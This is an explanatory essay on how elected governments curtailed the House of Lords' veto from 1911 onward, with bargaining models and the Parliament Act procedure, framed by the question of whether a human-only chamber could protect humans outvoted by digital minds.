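# How elected majorities curtailed the House of Lords, and whether a human-only chamber would meet the same fate

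## The House of Lords before 1911 and the idea of a human-only chamber

The House of Lords is the unelected upper house of the UK Parliament. Until 1911 it could block any bill from the elected lower house, the House of Commons, and most of its members had seats because they had inherited a noble title. Between 1911 and 2026, elected governments replaced that veto with a power to delay bills, shortened the delay, and removed the members who sat by inheritance.

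The same history bears on a proposal to reserve one legislative chamber for humans in a state where most voters are minds running on computers. If an elected majority could strip a chamber of hereditary nobles of its powers, a later majority might do the same to a chamber of humans.

### How a bill became law

Before 1911 both houses of the British Parliament, the Commons and the Lords, had to agree to the same text of a bill for it to become law. Voters in each constituency elected the members of the Commons. The party with a majority there normally formed the government, and its ministers introduced most of the important bills.

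A bill began with a first reading, which was a formality. At second reading members debated the principle and voted on it. A committee then went through the clauses, and the house took a final vote on the whole bill at third reading. The bill then went through the same stages in the other house. Hansard (1908), the official record of debates, shows the Lords receiving the Licensing Bill from the Commons on Friday 20 November 1908, reading it a first time, ordering its printing and setting the second reading for the following Wednesday. If the second house changed the text, the two houses sent amendments back and forth until they agreed or one side gave up. The monarch's assent, by then automatic, turned the bill into law.

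All this had to happen within a session, a working period of Parliament that usually lasted about a year. Bills left unfinished at the end of a session normally lapsed, and a government that still wanted one had to start again from first reading. Several sessions made up a Parliament, the period between two general elections, which at that time could last up to seven years.

The Lords had an absolute veto over all legislation from the Commons, a right they had always held, according to UK Parliament's *The Parliament Acts and the role of the Lords*. A government could send a rejected bill up again the next year, but the bill could not become law without the peers' consent, however many times they had refused it. Taxation was a partial exception because the Lords, by convention though not by law, let the government's finance bills through.

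### Who sat in the Lords

Around 1900, nearly every member was a hereditary peer, whose title passed down the family and normally carried a seat. Scottish peers, however, had met since the union of 1707 to elect sixteen of their number at each general election, according to the encyclopedia entry *Lords, House of*. The Church of England had 26 seats, for its two archbishops and 24 of its bishops. A few senior judges, the law lords, sat for life. No women sat until 1958.

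The peers were protective of the hereditary principle. In 1856 Queen Victoria gave the judge James Parke a title for his lifetime only, to give the government more legal expertise in the house. The Lords refused to let him take his seat, and the government had to give him a hereditary title instead. *House of Lords reform* (Salmon, 2025), which describes the case, dates the first law lords with seats for life to 1887.

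Inheritance also fixed the party balance. Salmon finds that the Lords stayed a Conservative chamber throughout the Victorian period, and that the Liberals, the other main party, peaked at 40% in 1880. Liberal prime ministers had tried to change this by creating new peers. In a 1907 debate recorded in Hansard, a Conservative MP counted 238 peerages created by Liberal governments since 1830 and 181 by Conservative ones. But new peers passed their seats to their heirs, who might not share their politics.

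In 1886 the Liberals split over Home Rule, the plan to give Ireland its own parliament for domestic affairs. Opponents of the plan left to form the Liberal Unionists and allied with the Conservatives; people called both groups Unionists. At the start of the 20th century, the alliance could count on 85% of potential members of the Lords, according to UK Parliament's *Ancestral make-up*. The history blog post *The Liberals in power (1906-14)* (2008) lists 602 members in the house that faced the new Liberal government in 1906, including 355 Conservatives, 124 Liberal Unionists, 88 Liberals and 25 bishops.

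### The growth of the Commons electorate

While the Lords kept their membership rules, Parliament changed the Commons several times through the Reform Acts, which widened the right to vote and redrew constituencies. Estimates of how much the first Act, in 1832, expanded the electorate are uncertain because nobody kept a register of voters before it. Hachette Learning, an educational publisher, says the electorate grew from 366,000 to 650,000, or about 18% of adult men. In *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?*, Spychal (2026) uses constituency returns to estimate a slightly lower share for 1847, at most 16.6% of men across the United Kingdom, with 20.8% in England and 7.5% in Ireland. The true UK figure was probably nearer 15%, since a man with property in several constituencies could appear on several registers.

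The Act of 1867 gave the vote to urban working men who met a property test, and the Act of 1884 extended it on similar terms to the counties. John Bercow, then Speaker of the Commons, gave the later totals in a lecture, *The Parliament Act of 1911* (2010).

| Date | Registered electorate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1832 Act | 366,000 | Hachette Learning |
| After the 1832 Act | 650,000 | Hachette Learning |
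| 1866 | 1.36 million | Bercow |
| 1869, after the 1867 Act | just under 2.5 million | Bercow |
| 1883 | just over 3.15 million | Bercow |
| 1885, after the 1884 Act | more than 5.7 million | Bercow |
| 1911 | 7.9 million | Bercow |

Population growth accounts for part of the rise, but the electorate of 1911 was still more than twenty times that of 1831. Bercow calls the system "semi-democratic". According to LSE, about 40% of men and all women lacked the vote at the 1885 election. Some men had more than one vote, and the politician Joseph Chamberlain is believed to have been entitled to six. Constituencies were so uneven that Romford had more than 60,000 electors in 1910, while Durham and Windsor had about a twentieth of that. Parliament did not give the vote to all men over 21 and most women over 30 until 1918, so the members who removed the Lords' veto in 1911 had been elected by a minority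 of adults.

### The veto at work

Salmon disputes the older view among historians that the Lords was in retreat after 1832. In the 1830s the peers rejected bills to admit Protestants outside the Church of England to Oxford and Cambridge, and bills to let Jews sit in Parliament, which they kept rejecting until 1858. They sometimes had public support. When the Whigs, forerunners of the Liberals, tried in 1835 to take the vote from freemen, a class of town electors, the Lords rewrote the bill, freemen across the country rallied to the peers, and the government gave way.

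The peers treated Conservative governments far more gently. They passed the repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, although most of them were landowners who gained from those tariffs on grain, and they passed the Reform Act of 1867 despite deep misgivings. Conservative ministers had proposed both. Salmon thinks this is a large part of why the House survived the century unreformed, because open clashes between the peers and the Commons stayed rare as long as Conservative governments brought in reforms themselves.

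The most lopsided clash was over Irish Home Rule. In 1893 the Liberal prime minister, William Gladstone, whose government depended on Irish Nationalist votes, got a Home Rule bill through the Commons. The Lords rejected it by 419 votes to 41, in their largest vote of the century. The Conservative leader, the Marquess of Salisbury, justified this by arguing that the Commons could misjudge the nation, that the last election had given no clear mandate for Home Rule, and that the Lords were entitled to hold such a bill back until voters had endorsed it. Historians call this his referendal theory, because under it a general election served as a kind of referendum.

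The 1895 election gave Salisbury and his allies a substantial majority, which seemed to prove him right about Home Rule. His theory that the Lords safeguarded the voters is harder to accept as a general account of the chamber's purpose, because such a safeguard would have stopped some Conservative bills too, and the Lords almost never did.

The Liberals won a huge Commons majority in 1906, but the House of Lords was unchanged. During the campaign the Conservative leader, Arthur Balfour, had said that his side should control the country's destinies "whether in power or whether in Opposition". The first major bill to fail was the Education Bill, which would have put church schools that received local taxes under local authorities and stopped those authorities from applying religious tests to teachers. The Lords amended it until it did roughly the opposite of what the government intended. When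 the Commons rejected the amendments, the peers voted by 142 to 53 on 19 December 1906 to keep them, and the prime minister, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, abandoned the bill. The Journal of Liberal History quotes his protest that the Lords were the "willing servant" of one party and thwarted the other even after the country had voted for it.

In the same session, the Lords blocked the Plural Voting Bill, which would have stopped men from voting in more than one constituency. They later blocked several Scottish land bills, and in November 1908 they rejected the Licensing Bill, which would have cut the number of public houses, by 272 votes to 96 at second reading. According to the Press Association's *The Licensing Bill*, every peer in that majority was a Unionist, while both archbishops and eleven bishops voted with the government.

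The peers were selective about which bills they rejected. Many of them detested the Trade Disputes Bill of 1906, which protected trade unions from being sued over strikes, but they let it through. The Conservative MP Samuel Roberts told the Commons in 1907 that they did so because they were satisfied that working people wanted it. He defended the rejections in the same way, saying that voters wanted religious teaching in schools and that a bill against plural voting ought to come with fairer constituencies. An elector in one of five small Irish boroughs, he said, had about eighteen times the voting power of an elector in Romford. He added that if ministers disagreed, they could call an election on the question.

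Roberts had a point about the constituencies, but his test for everything else left the peers to decide when the public had spoken. Wales, for example, had returned a Liberal majority at nine general elections in a row, one of its MPs said in the same debate, and still had little hope of getting the laws on land, temperance and the established church that it kept voting for.

Counts of the bills the Lords stopped vary by source and by whether they include heavily amended bills. A New Zealand newspaper's list (Papers Past, 1911) includes fourteen Liberal measures that the Lords rejected, wrecked or mutilated between 1906 and 1910, but no Conservative government bills in the 42 years it covers. The list is partisan, but the absence of Conservative bills fits Salmon's finding that they nearly always passed.

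In June 1907 the Commons answered with a resolution that the law should restrict the Lords' power, so that "within the limits of a single Parliament" the elected house would have the final decision. The resolution only stated an opinion, so the Lords kept their veto. Hansard (1909) shows that MPs were still asking for a bill to put it into effect in February 1909. That November the Lords rejected the government's budget, and the dispute became a constitutional crisis.

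### Digital minds and a chamber for humans

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, such as an AI system or a detailed simulation of a human brain, and that might have moral or political claims of its own. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) define the term more narrowly as a computer system capable of subjective experience. They asked 67 researchers and forecasters when the first would arrive, and the median estimates were a 20% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2050. They warn that their sample probably leans towards people who already take the idea seriously.

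A digital majority is an electorate in which digital minds with the vote outnumber humans. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. If such minds also had equal political rights (whether they should is disputed), ordinary democratic principles would give them control of the state, including taxes, benefits and property law.

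A human-only chamber is a proposed legislative house that reserves its seats for humans. It would be meant to protect humans once they became a persistent minority, a group that loses most votes because it is permanently outnumbered. Humans might elect its members or choose them another way, and the chamber might be able to veto bills outright or only delay them.

The House of Lords before 1911 is a natural precedent for a human-only chamber. Apart from some bishops and judges, its members qualified by birth, which no one could change by persuasion or election. The House of Commons represented a far larger and faster-growing electorate, but on paper the peers were safe because no bill could become law without their consent. A human-only chamber would start from much the same position, with being human as the qualification instead of noble descent. An important difference is that the peers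 were a few hundred of the most privileged people in the country, whereas a human-only chamber would represent every human in the state, rich or poor.

No national legislature has a chamber that reserves seats for humans to protect their representation from non-human voters. Legislatures today consist entirely of humans only because nobody else can vote or stand for election. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* notes that AI systems have no rights or responsibilities under existing law. Some American lawmakers want to keep it that way. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) describes an Ohio bill declaring that no AI system shall be considered conscious, and a Missouri bill that would class all AI systems as "non-sentient entities".

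## How the threat to create new peers ended the absolute veto

In November 1909 the Lords rejected what became known as the People's Budget, drawn up by David Lloyd George, the Liberal chancellor of the exchequer. It was meant to raise an extra £16 million, mainly for old age pensions and new battleships. Bercow lists a supertax on the highest incomes, death duties on estates over £5,000, taxes on land, and higher duties on alcohol, tobacco and liquor licences. Some of these measures would ordinarily have gone into separate bills, but Lloyd George put them in the budget because the peers did not normally block finance bills.

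Constitutional authorities had tentatively concluded that the Lords could not amend a budget but could reject one outright. On 30 November the peers rejected the budget by 350 votes to 75, according to the Journal of Liberal History. Lord Lansdowne, the leader of the Unionist peers, had moved that the house was "not justified in giving its consent" until the country had judged the bill, according to a press cable in Papers Past's *The Budget*.

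Salisbury had used the same argument against Home Rule, but applying it to taxation went much further. No government can carry on without money, so peers who could refuse a budget could force an election whenever they liked. Evans (2024), in *Two Houses go to war*, writes that the peers were in effect claiming a right to decide who formed the government.

### Two elections in 1910

The prime minister, Herbert Henry Asquith, called an election for January 1910. The Liberals won 275 seats, the Unionists 273, the Irish Nationalists 82 and Labour 40. The Unionists won more votes than the Liberals, according to Bodleian Libraries' *100 years ago*, but both smaller parties supported Asquith against the Lords. In April the peers passed the budget without a vote.

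Asquith now depended on the Irish Nationalists, who wanted the veto gone because it blocked Home Rule. His Parliament Bill would replace the veto with a power to delay most bills for about two years. But the bill also needed the peers' consent, which everyone expected them to refuse. On 14 April Asquith told the Commons that he would not call another election unless he could be sure that the voters' decision would become law in the new Parliament. In practice, he could be sure only if the King was ready to create peers.

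Edward VII had told ministers that he would want a second election before he created any new peers. He died on 6 May, and his son George V came to the throne with no experience of such a dispute. The party leaders then held a private conference that lasted until November. *Life of Herbert Henry Asquith, Lord Oxford and Asquith* (Spender and Asquith, 1932) describes how it failed. (Cyril Asquith was the prime minister's son, and the book generally defends his father.) Both sides accepted that joint sittings of the two houses should settle disputes over ordinary bills. The Unionists wanted a referendum for Home Rule and other constitutional changes, but the Liberals refused.

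### The power to create peers

The Crown could create any number of peers, and by convention it acted on ministers' advice. Asquith told George V that there were only two legal ways to bring the Lords into line with the Commons. The King could withhold the writs that summoned peers to Parliament, which no monarch had done for centuries, or he could create new peers.

Only Queen Anne had actually packed the house. At the turn of 1711 and 1712, she made twelve new peers so that her Tory ministers could get a peace treaty with France through a house with a Whig majority. In an August 1911 debate recorded in Hansard, Balfour recalled that Sir Miles Wharton had turned down a peerage at the time. Wharton said he had always understood a peerage to be a reward for past services, and this one was for services still to come.

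In 1832 the threat alone of creating new peers was enough to get the Reform Bill through the House of Lords. The Lords had rejected the bill the previous autumn, and when it came back they voted to postpone the clause that took seats away from small boroughs. The prime minister, Earl Grey, asked William IV to create enough peers to pass the bill. After an attempt to form a different government failed, William agreed to create a large number of peers, and the Duke of Wellington guided the Lords in giving way.

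Balfour and Asquith disagreed about whether the threat to create peers in 1832 justified making the same threat in 1911. Balfour said that almost the whole country had wanted the Reform Bill. Asquith replied that only one election, in 1831, had been fought on that bill, whereas voters had considered the Parliament Bill twice. This slightly overstated his case, since the election of January 1910 was mostly about the budget.

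Balfour's more serious objection was that a second chamber is useless if ministers can add members to it until it agrees with them. If the Lords were unfit for their job, he said, Parliament should reform them by law. But any such law needed the Lords' consent.

### The King's secret pledge

On 15 November 1910 the cabinet told George V that it could advise an election only if he agreed to use his powers to carry out the government's policy should voters return "an adequate majority" for it. This would include creating peers if necessary. The cabinet asked him to keep the agreement secret until the occasion arose. The next day Asquith went to Buckingham Palace with Lord Crewe, the Liberal leader in the Lords, and the King agreed. Asquith later said that the King "felt he had no alternative".

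If the King had refused, the government would have resigned. Asquith thought Balfour would then have either declined to take over or fallen within a week, because the Commons would have refused him money. An election would have followed anyway, with the King's conduct as one of the issues.

Bercow cites an account by the historian Robert Rhodes James that one of the King's two private secretaries wanted the King to resist, while the other falsely told him that Balfour would not take office. If this account is right, the King gave his pledge partly because of a lie. Even so, a Balfour government would have had no majority in the Commons.

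The pledge depended on an adequate majority, but nobody had fixed its size. Asquith later said the pledge also depended on the form of the bill after debate, so he objected when people called it a guarantee. The King added the condition that the bill go before the Lords ahead of the election.

The December election changed little. The Liberals and the Unionists won 272 seats each, the Irish Nationalists 84 and Labour 42, which gave the government and its allies a majority of 126. Spender and Asquith are right that a majority of that size in the whole kingdom met any reasonable test, although Unionists pointed out that they had won England by fourteen seats.

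Asquith had told the King that the peers would probably give way once they knew he was prepared to create new peers, so that he would never have to. But ministers did not tell the peers for eight months, to keep the King out of party politics. Meanwhile, the Unionist leaders committed themselves ever more deeply to opposing the bill.

Balfour reportedly said he would have acted quite differently if he had known all the facts. He may have been exaggerating, since he had already guessed in December 1910 that ministers would ask the King for pledges. But a threat can only deter people who have heard it, and by July 1911 the Unionist leaders could hardly retreat without visible proof that they had no choice.

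### From amendments to an ultimatum

The Parliament Bill cleared the Commons in May 1911. That month Lansdowne introduced a bill to make the Lords a smaller house, with some members elected and others appointed. It would also have limited the Crown to five new peers a year, making a mass creation impossible. His fellow peers listened in near silence. Lord Morley, speaking for the government, said that such a reform might be added to the Parliament Bill but could not replace it, and Lansdowne's bill went no further.

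The peers then gave the Parliament Bill a second reading and rewrote it in committee. Their version required a referendum on Home Rule and on any other measure that a new joint committee considered grave enough. On 14 July the cabinet told the King that these changes amounted to rejecting the bill, and that a third election was out of the question. Three days later he accepted the cabinet's advice to create peers if the Lords persisted. Lloyd George told Lansdowne and Balfour of the King's decision on 18 July, and Asquith confirmed it in a letter that Lansdowne took to his meeting with the Unionist peers on 21 July.

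Asquith's list of possible peers had 249 names, according to PoliticsHome. It included the novelist Thomas Hardy, the playwright J. M. Barrie, the classical scholar Gilbert Murray, General Baden-Powell and the tea merchant Sir Thomas Lipton. Crewe let it be known that the actual number of new peers would be between 300 and 400. The government had even planned the ceremonies, which would admit six new peers an hour.

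The larger number made sense because the Unionists had outnumbered the Liberals by 391 in the house of 1906. Asquith would have needed about 400 new peers to be safe if everybody turned up. Even with all 249 men on the list, the 75 peers who supported the budget in 1909 would have lost to the 350 who opposed it.

### Why some peers thought it was a bluff

By now the Unionist peers had split into hedgers, who would let the bill through to avoid a mass creation of peers, and ditchers, who would fight it to the end. According to the Journal of Liberal History's *The House of Lords pass the Parliament Bill*, Lansdowne and Lord Curzon led the hedgers. The ditchers followed Lord Halsbury, a former lord chancellor. His chief organiser, Lord Willoughby de Broke, recruited among the "backwoodsmen", peers who seldom came to Westminster and whom the party whips barely knew.

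The ditchers had reason to doubt the threat. No monarch had ever created more than a dozen peers to win a vote, and now ministers were talking about hundreds. Liberals had been threatening the Lords since the 1890s without doing much about it. Some peers thought the King would not actually create the new peers, and the Unionist leaders had behaved all spring as if there were no danger that he would. In January Lansdowne had asked the King whether ministers would really want 300 new peers just to defeat an amendment that protected the constitution. Even after the meeting of 21 July, many ditchers refused to believe what they had heard.

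Others expected ministers to create new peers, but only a small number. If ministers created just enough to outvote the ditchers, the Unionists would still have a majority whenever the rest of their members attended. Balfour had been willing to resist even if it led to a small creation, but dropped the idea because Lansdowne feared that any creation might become a large one. Lord Salisbury, son of the former prime minister, also argued that a future Unionist government could create two or three hundred peers itself. Lord Midleton, a hedger, replied that the party could hardly denounce a mass creation as an outrage and then carry out another.

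The government dealt with both hopes on 10 August, in the final debate reported in Hansard (1911). Morley read out a statement that, if the Lords defeated the bill that night, the King would agree to create enough peers to overcome "any possible combination of the different Parties in opposition". He read it again at a peer's request, and said that every vote against him was a vote for "a large and prompt creation of Peers". Willoughby de Broke, who had quoted a Liberal newspaper's view that such talk was only meant to frighten the house, said he still agreed with it. Morley called this a "pure, absolute delusion". According to The Spectator (1911), the statement had a great effect on the debate.

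### The choice as a decision tree

The peers' options on 10 August looked like this:

- **They give way.** The Parliament Bill becomes law. The peers lose the veto, but the Unionists keep their majority and can use it to delay bills.
- **They insist on their amendments.**
  - **The pledge is real.** The government ends the session, creates the peers and passes the bill in a new one. The Unionists lose the veto and their majority too, so they cannot even delay bills.
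  - **The pledge is a bluff.** The bill fails. The peers keep the veto for the time being, and the government has to back down, resign or risk a third election.

Suppose a peer valued the veto at V, the power to delay at D, and the loss of both at zero, and put the chance that the threat was a bluff at b. Giving way was worth D for certain, while holding out was worth b × V on average, so holding out made sense only if b was greater than D/V. A peer who valued delay a quarter as much as the veto should have held out only if he thought the chance of a bluff was above 25%. Such an estimate was plausible before July. After Morley's statement, b was close to zero, and even a modest power of delay was worth more than holding out.

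Much of the debate was about how long the Lords could still delay a bill. Midleton thought that two years would give the Unionists time to turn the country against Home Rule, whereas a house full of new Liberal peers could pass it within a year. Lord Templetown, who spoke for Unionist clubs in Ireland, put the delay at eighteen months and considered it worthless. He had asked the clubs how they wanted him to vote, and 121 of them told him to resist.

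Peers like Templetown could resist without believing that the government was bluffing. If delay was worth nothing, they lost nothing by making the government carry out its threat. Some also valued resistance for reasons that the tree leaves out. The Duke of Northumberland argued that the party would never rally the country unless voters saw it stand by its principles whatever the result.

Lord Rosebery, a former Liberal prime minister who hated the bill, thought this was a poor bargain. He asked whether any general would choose to win a skirmish if it meant his whole army would be destroyed the next day. Halsbury argued that a defeat would kill the bill until the next session, but the government could start a new session almost at once. Rosebery expected that to take a month or six weeks, and no hedger could see how the ditchers would stop the bill after that.

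### The vote of 10 August 1911

Most Unionist peers had accepted this reasoning before the debate began. By 30 July, 305 of them had declared their support for Lansdowne, according to Papers Past's *"Stalwarts" Dwindling*. But he was advising them to abstain, and the Liberals had only about eighty votes. If every hedger had followed his advice, the ditchers would have won the vote and brought on the mass creation of peers that the hedgers were trying to prevent. Some Unionists therefore had to vote for a bill they detested, though each would have preferred someone else to do it. Lord Winchilsea said in July that he and others were willing to do so.

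The deciding motion was that the house should not insist on Lansdowne's amendment, which kept Home Rule out of the bill's reach. According to a cable in Papers Past, the two sides looked about equal, with the ditchers perhaps ahead, until some thirty Unionists joined the government's supporters at the last moment. The motion passed by 131 votes to 114. PoliticsHome counts 81 Liberals, 37 Unionists and 13 bishops in the majority. Without the Unionists and bishops, the government would have lost by 33, and nine peers changing sides would have reversed the result.

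George V wrote in his diary that night that he had been "spared any further humiliation by a creation of peers", as quoted in Hardie's *The King and the Constitutional Crisis of 1911*. The Parliament Act became law on 18 August. The hedgers had achieved their aim, since the Act left the party balance in the Lords unchanged, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament Act 1911*.

### What the threat needed in order to work

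The threat worked because the King, who was outside the Lords, could add members without limit, and because the elected government could get him to do it. He would not use this power until the government had won an election on the question, and the government could not appoint peers without him. If the Unionists had won in December 1910, his pledge to create peers would have lapsed. If Balfour had been able to form a government with a majority in the Commons, the King could have refused Asquith and made Balfour prime minister instead.

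Creating peers en masse would also have had drawbacks for the government. As with earlier Liberal creations, the new seats would have outlasted the bill and passed to heirs whose politics were uncertain. A later Unionist government could also have done what Salisbury suggested. Morley disliked the idea, and Spender and Asquith recall that he kept hinting his conscience might not allow it. These drawbacks gave ministers good reason to hope that the threat would be enough, but they also helped the ditchers persuade themselves that it was empty.

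The threat to create new peers would have failed against a chamber with a fixed number of seats, or one whose members only voters could choose. Balfour pointed out in 1911 that the American constitution gave the government no way to flood the Senate with new members.

The Lords nearly gained such protection in 1719, when a Whig government, worried by the peers Queen Anne had created, introduced a Peerage Bill that would have stopped most new peerages. The bill did not pass. If it had, George V could not have promised Asquith hundreds of new peers unless Parliament first repealed the limit, and the Lords could have used their veto to block the repeal.

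## How the Parliament Act procedure replaces a veto with a delay

Under the Parliament Act, a bill can now go to the monarch for assent without the Lords' agreement if the Commons passes it in two successive sessions and the Lords refuse it both times. According to UK Parliament, the original Act set a two-year delay over three sessions, and an amending Act of 1949 reduced this to one year over two sessions.

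### Money bills

The Lords have the least power over taxes and spending. The amended Act defines a money bill as one that deals only with taxation, public spending, government loans and closely related matters. The Speaker, the MP who presides over the House of Commons, decides which bills qualify, after consulting two other MPs if practicable. The Lords have a month from receiving a money bill to pass it without amendment. If they don't, it can become law without their consent.

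The definition of a money bill is narrow. According to the Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024), finance bills, which carry out the budget, more often than not fall outside it because they also cover matters such as tax administration.

No bill has ever become law under these rules, according to the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Section 2 of the Parliament Act 1911* (2019), a guide for the lawyers who draft government bills. But the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* describes the rules as in fairly regular use. This is probably because Speakers often certify money bills and the Lords pass them in time, so the Commons has never had to override a refusal.

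### The conditions for other bills

A different procedure covers almost every other public bill, meaning a bill that changes the general law. These conditions apply:

- The Commons passes the bill in two successive sessions and sends it to the Lords at least a month before the end of each.
- At least a year separates the bill's second reading in the Commons in the first session from its third reading there in the next.
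- The text is the same both times, apart from a few permitted changes.
- The Lords reject the bill in both sessions.
- The Speaker certifies that the Commons has complied with the Act.

The year starts when MPs approve the principle of the bill, often months before the Lords receive it, so part of the delay has passed before peers start work. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel puts the shortest possible time from that vote to royal assent at a little over 13 months. If the second session runs its normal course, the wait can approach two years. An election between the two sessions makes no legal difference, although the new House of Commons may no longer want the bill.

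The Commons must pass the same text in the second session, but it may update details that have gone out of date, usually just the year in the bill's title. It may also include amendments that the Lords made in the first session. Any other change would make it a different bill, and the count of sessions would start again.

The rule can keep outdated text in a bill. The new Scottish Parliament took over responsibility for the subject in Scotland while the bill that became the Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 2000 was going through its two sessions. The bill still applied to Scotland, and removing Scotland from it would not have counted as a permitted update.

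The Act gets around this problem by letting the Commons attach a separate list of suggested amendments when it sends the bill up for the second time. If the Lords agree to one of them, it goes into the final Act even if they reject the bill. If they agree to none, the Commons can still have its original text enacted.

England and Fox (2026), in *The assisted dying bill*, count four occasions when MPs debated suggested amendments and two when they formally proposed any, and report that the Lords have never accepted one. The device has been more useful than this count suggests. In 1976, according to the drafters' guide, peers moved amendments identical to those the Commons had suggested to a trade union bill, and passed the bill in the ordinary way.

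A bill counts as rejected by the Lords if the session ends before the two houses have agreed on a text, even if the peers never began to debate it or passed it with small amendments that the Commons never considered. Without this rule, the Lords could have kept their veto by doing nothing.

In the second session, peers can delay a bill longest by keeping it alive until the session ends instead of voting it down. On 15 December 1998 they refused a second reading to a bill that introduced party lists for elections to the European Parliament, and it became law on 14 January 1999, ten months before the session ended. But they gave the sexual offences bill a second reading in April 2000, spent one day on it in committee in November, and never formally rejected it. The Speaker treated it as rejected on 30 November, the last day of the session.

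No court can question the Speaker's certificate, so the Commons' own presiding officer decides whether the Commons has met the conditions for overriding the Lords. The Commons can still vote to stop the bill from going for royal assent, but it never has. In 1991, 14 MPs signed a motion to stop the War Crimes Bill this way, but the government gave MPs no time to debate it.

### The Hunting Act step by step

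The Hunting Act 2004, which banned hunting with dogs in England and Wales, illustrates the whole procedure. The dates below come from Hansard's *Hunting Bill*, the magazine *Horse & Hound* and the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel.

| Date | Event | Effect under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2002 | A minister announces a bill to license foxhunting | The one-year period will start at second reading |
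| 1 July 2003 | MPs change the bill into an outright ban by 362 votes to 154 | None yet |
| 9 July 2003 | The Commons gives the bill a third reading | The text is now fixed |
| End of the 2002–03 session | The Lords have not finished with the bill | First rejection |
| 15 September 2004 | The Commons takes up the identical bill again, with one suggested amendment | More than a year has passed, and the session has two months left |
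| 16 November 2004 | MPs turn down the Lords' amendments and a compromise that would have allowed registered hunting | The houses still disagree |
| 18 November 2004 | Last-day messages between the houses end in deadlock | Second rejection, certificate and royal assent |

The Lords delayed the hunting ban for 16 months after MPs first passed it. They also rejected a suggested amendment that would have postponed parts of the ban, so hunting became illegal sooner than the government had offered.

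### What the Acts do not cover

The Lords keep their full powers over several kinds of measure. UK Parliament's *The Parliament Acts* lists most of them, and the others follow from the wording of the 1911 Act.

- **Bills to prolong a Parliament beyond five years.** Without this exclusion, a Commons majority could put off the election at which voters might remove it. In a 2005 case on the Acts, most of the nine judges thought the Commons could not get around the exclusion by first using the procedure to delete it.
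- **Bills that start in the Lords.** The Commons cannot send such a bill up in both sessions. A government that expects trouble from the peers therefore has a good reason to start in the Commons.
- **Bills that reach the Lords less than a month before the session ends.**
- **Private bills.** These apply only to particular people or organisations. They are easily confused with private members' bills, which are public bills introduced by MPs or peers who are not ministers. The Acts do cover private members' bills that start in the Commons.
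- **Bills to confirm provisional orders.** This is a form of legislation that ministers now hardly ever use.
- **Secondary legislation.** Ministers make these rules under powers that an earlier Act gave them. The Parliament Acts apply only to bills, so where such a rule needs the Lords' approval, the Commons cannot use the procedure to override a refusal.

The procedure is also too slow to override the Lords on a new bill late in a Parliament. In early 2024, when the government was trying to pass a bill on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda, the Parliament had about nine months left. Evans points out that this was not enough time for the procedure, so the Lords could have held up the Rwanda bill, or any other new bill, until after the election. For the last year or so of a Parliament, peers have something close to the power Salisbury claimed for them in the 1890s, to make a government win an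 election before it gets its bill.

### The bills that have gone through the procedure

Since 1911 the Commons has passed seven Acts without the Lords' consent. In three other cases, the government reintroduced a bill in a second session and the Lords then accepted it.

| Bill | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Government of Ireland Act 1914 | Home Rule | Passed without the Lords |
| Welsh Church Act 1914 | End the Church of England's official status in Wales | Passed without the Lords |
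| Parliament Act 1949 | Shorten the Lords' delay | Passed without the Lords |
| War Crimes Act 1991 | Allow trials in Britain for Second World War crimes committed abroad | Passed without the Lords |
| European Parliamentary Elections Act 1999 | Introduce party lists | Passed without the Lords |
| Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 2000 | Equalise the age of consent for gay and straight people | Passed without the Lords |
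| Hunting Act 2004 | Ban hunting with dogs | Passed without the Lords |
| Temperance (Scotland) Act 1913 | Let Scottish districts vote to restrict alcohol sales | Accepted after government concessions |
| Trade Union and Labour Relations (Amendment) Act 1976 | Widen trade union rights | Accepted |
| Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act 1977 | Nationalise both industries | Accepted |

The War Crimes Act is the only Act passed under this procedure that came from a Conservative government. The Lords were still lenient towards Conservative bills after they lost the veto.

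The small number of uses is a poor guide to how much the procedure matters. The Hansard Society believes that peers often back down in the first session because they know the Commons can override them, but says nobody can accurately estimate how often. Governments may also compromise early to avoid the delay, and those bills do not appear in the table either.

In 1949 the Labour government wanted its bill to nationalise the iron and steel industry to take effect on 1 May 1950. The Lords voted to postpone this to 1 July 1951, after the next general election, which had to take place by July 1950. The government could have waited for a second session and used the Parliament Act, but by then the date in its own bill might have passed, making the law unworkable. The bill went through in the first session with a date of 1 January 1951, six months earlier than the Lords had asked for but still late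 enough for the election to come before the takeover.

### What a year's delay is worth

How much a government should concede to avoid a delay depends on how impatient it is and how likely the bill is to survive. Suppose a bill is worth V to the government if it becomes law now. Waiting a year multiplies that value by d, a number below 1, and the bill dies during the wait with probability p. A government that refuses to compromise can then expect a value of (1 − p) × d × V.

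If it instead gives up changes worth C, it gets V − C straight away. Compromising is the better choice as long as V − C is larger than the value of waiting. The most it should concede is therefore:

C = V(1 − (1 − p)d)

If a bill is worth 100, d is 0.9 and p is 0.3, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 100 = 63, so the government should concede up to 37. If the bill were certain to survive, the government should concede no more than 10. So most of the peers' bargaining power in this example comes from the chance that the bill will die.

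A longer delay compounds both effects. If the same figures apply to each year of a two-year wait, the bill is worth about 40 at the start, so the government should concede up to 60. Under an absolute veto, waiting is worth nothing, so the government should accept almost any version of the bill that it prefers to no bill.

These figures are upper limits. Peers who hold out may end up with the original text and none of their changes, so they have reason to settle for less.

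A delayed bill can still die. The Lords rejected the Liberals' new Plural Voting Bill twice under the 1911 Act, and the government dropped it before the third attempt because war broke out. In March 2007 the attorney general told the Lords that, if they rejected a bill to allow some fraud trials without a jury, the government would bring it back in the same form. They rejected it anyway, and the government never reintroduced it, so the threat proved empty, unlike the threat of new peers in August 1911.

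The political scientists George Tsebelis and Jeannette Money use a fuller version of the same reasoning in *A model of intercameral bargaining* (1997). They treat each house as a single player with its own preferred version of a bill. Their model borrows from one by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which two people take turns proposing how to divide a dollar, and each round of waiting reduces what a deal is worth to them. The more impatient player does worse because the other loses less by waiting.

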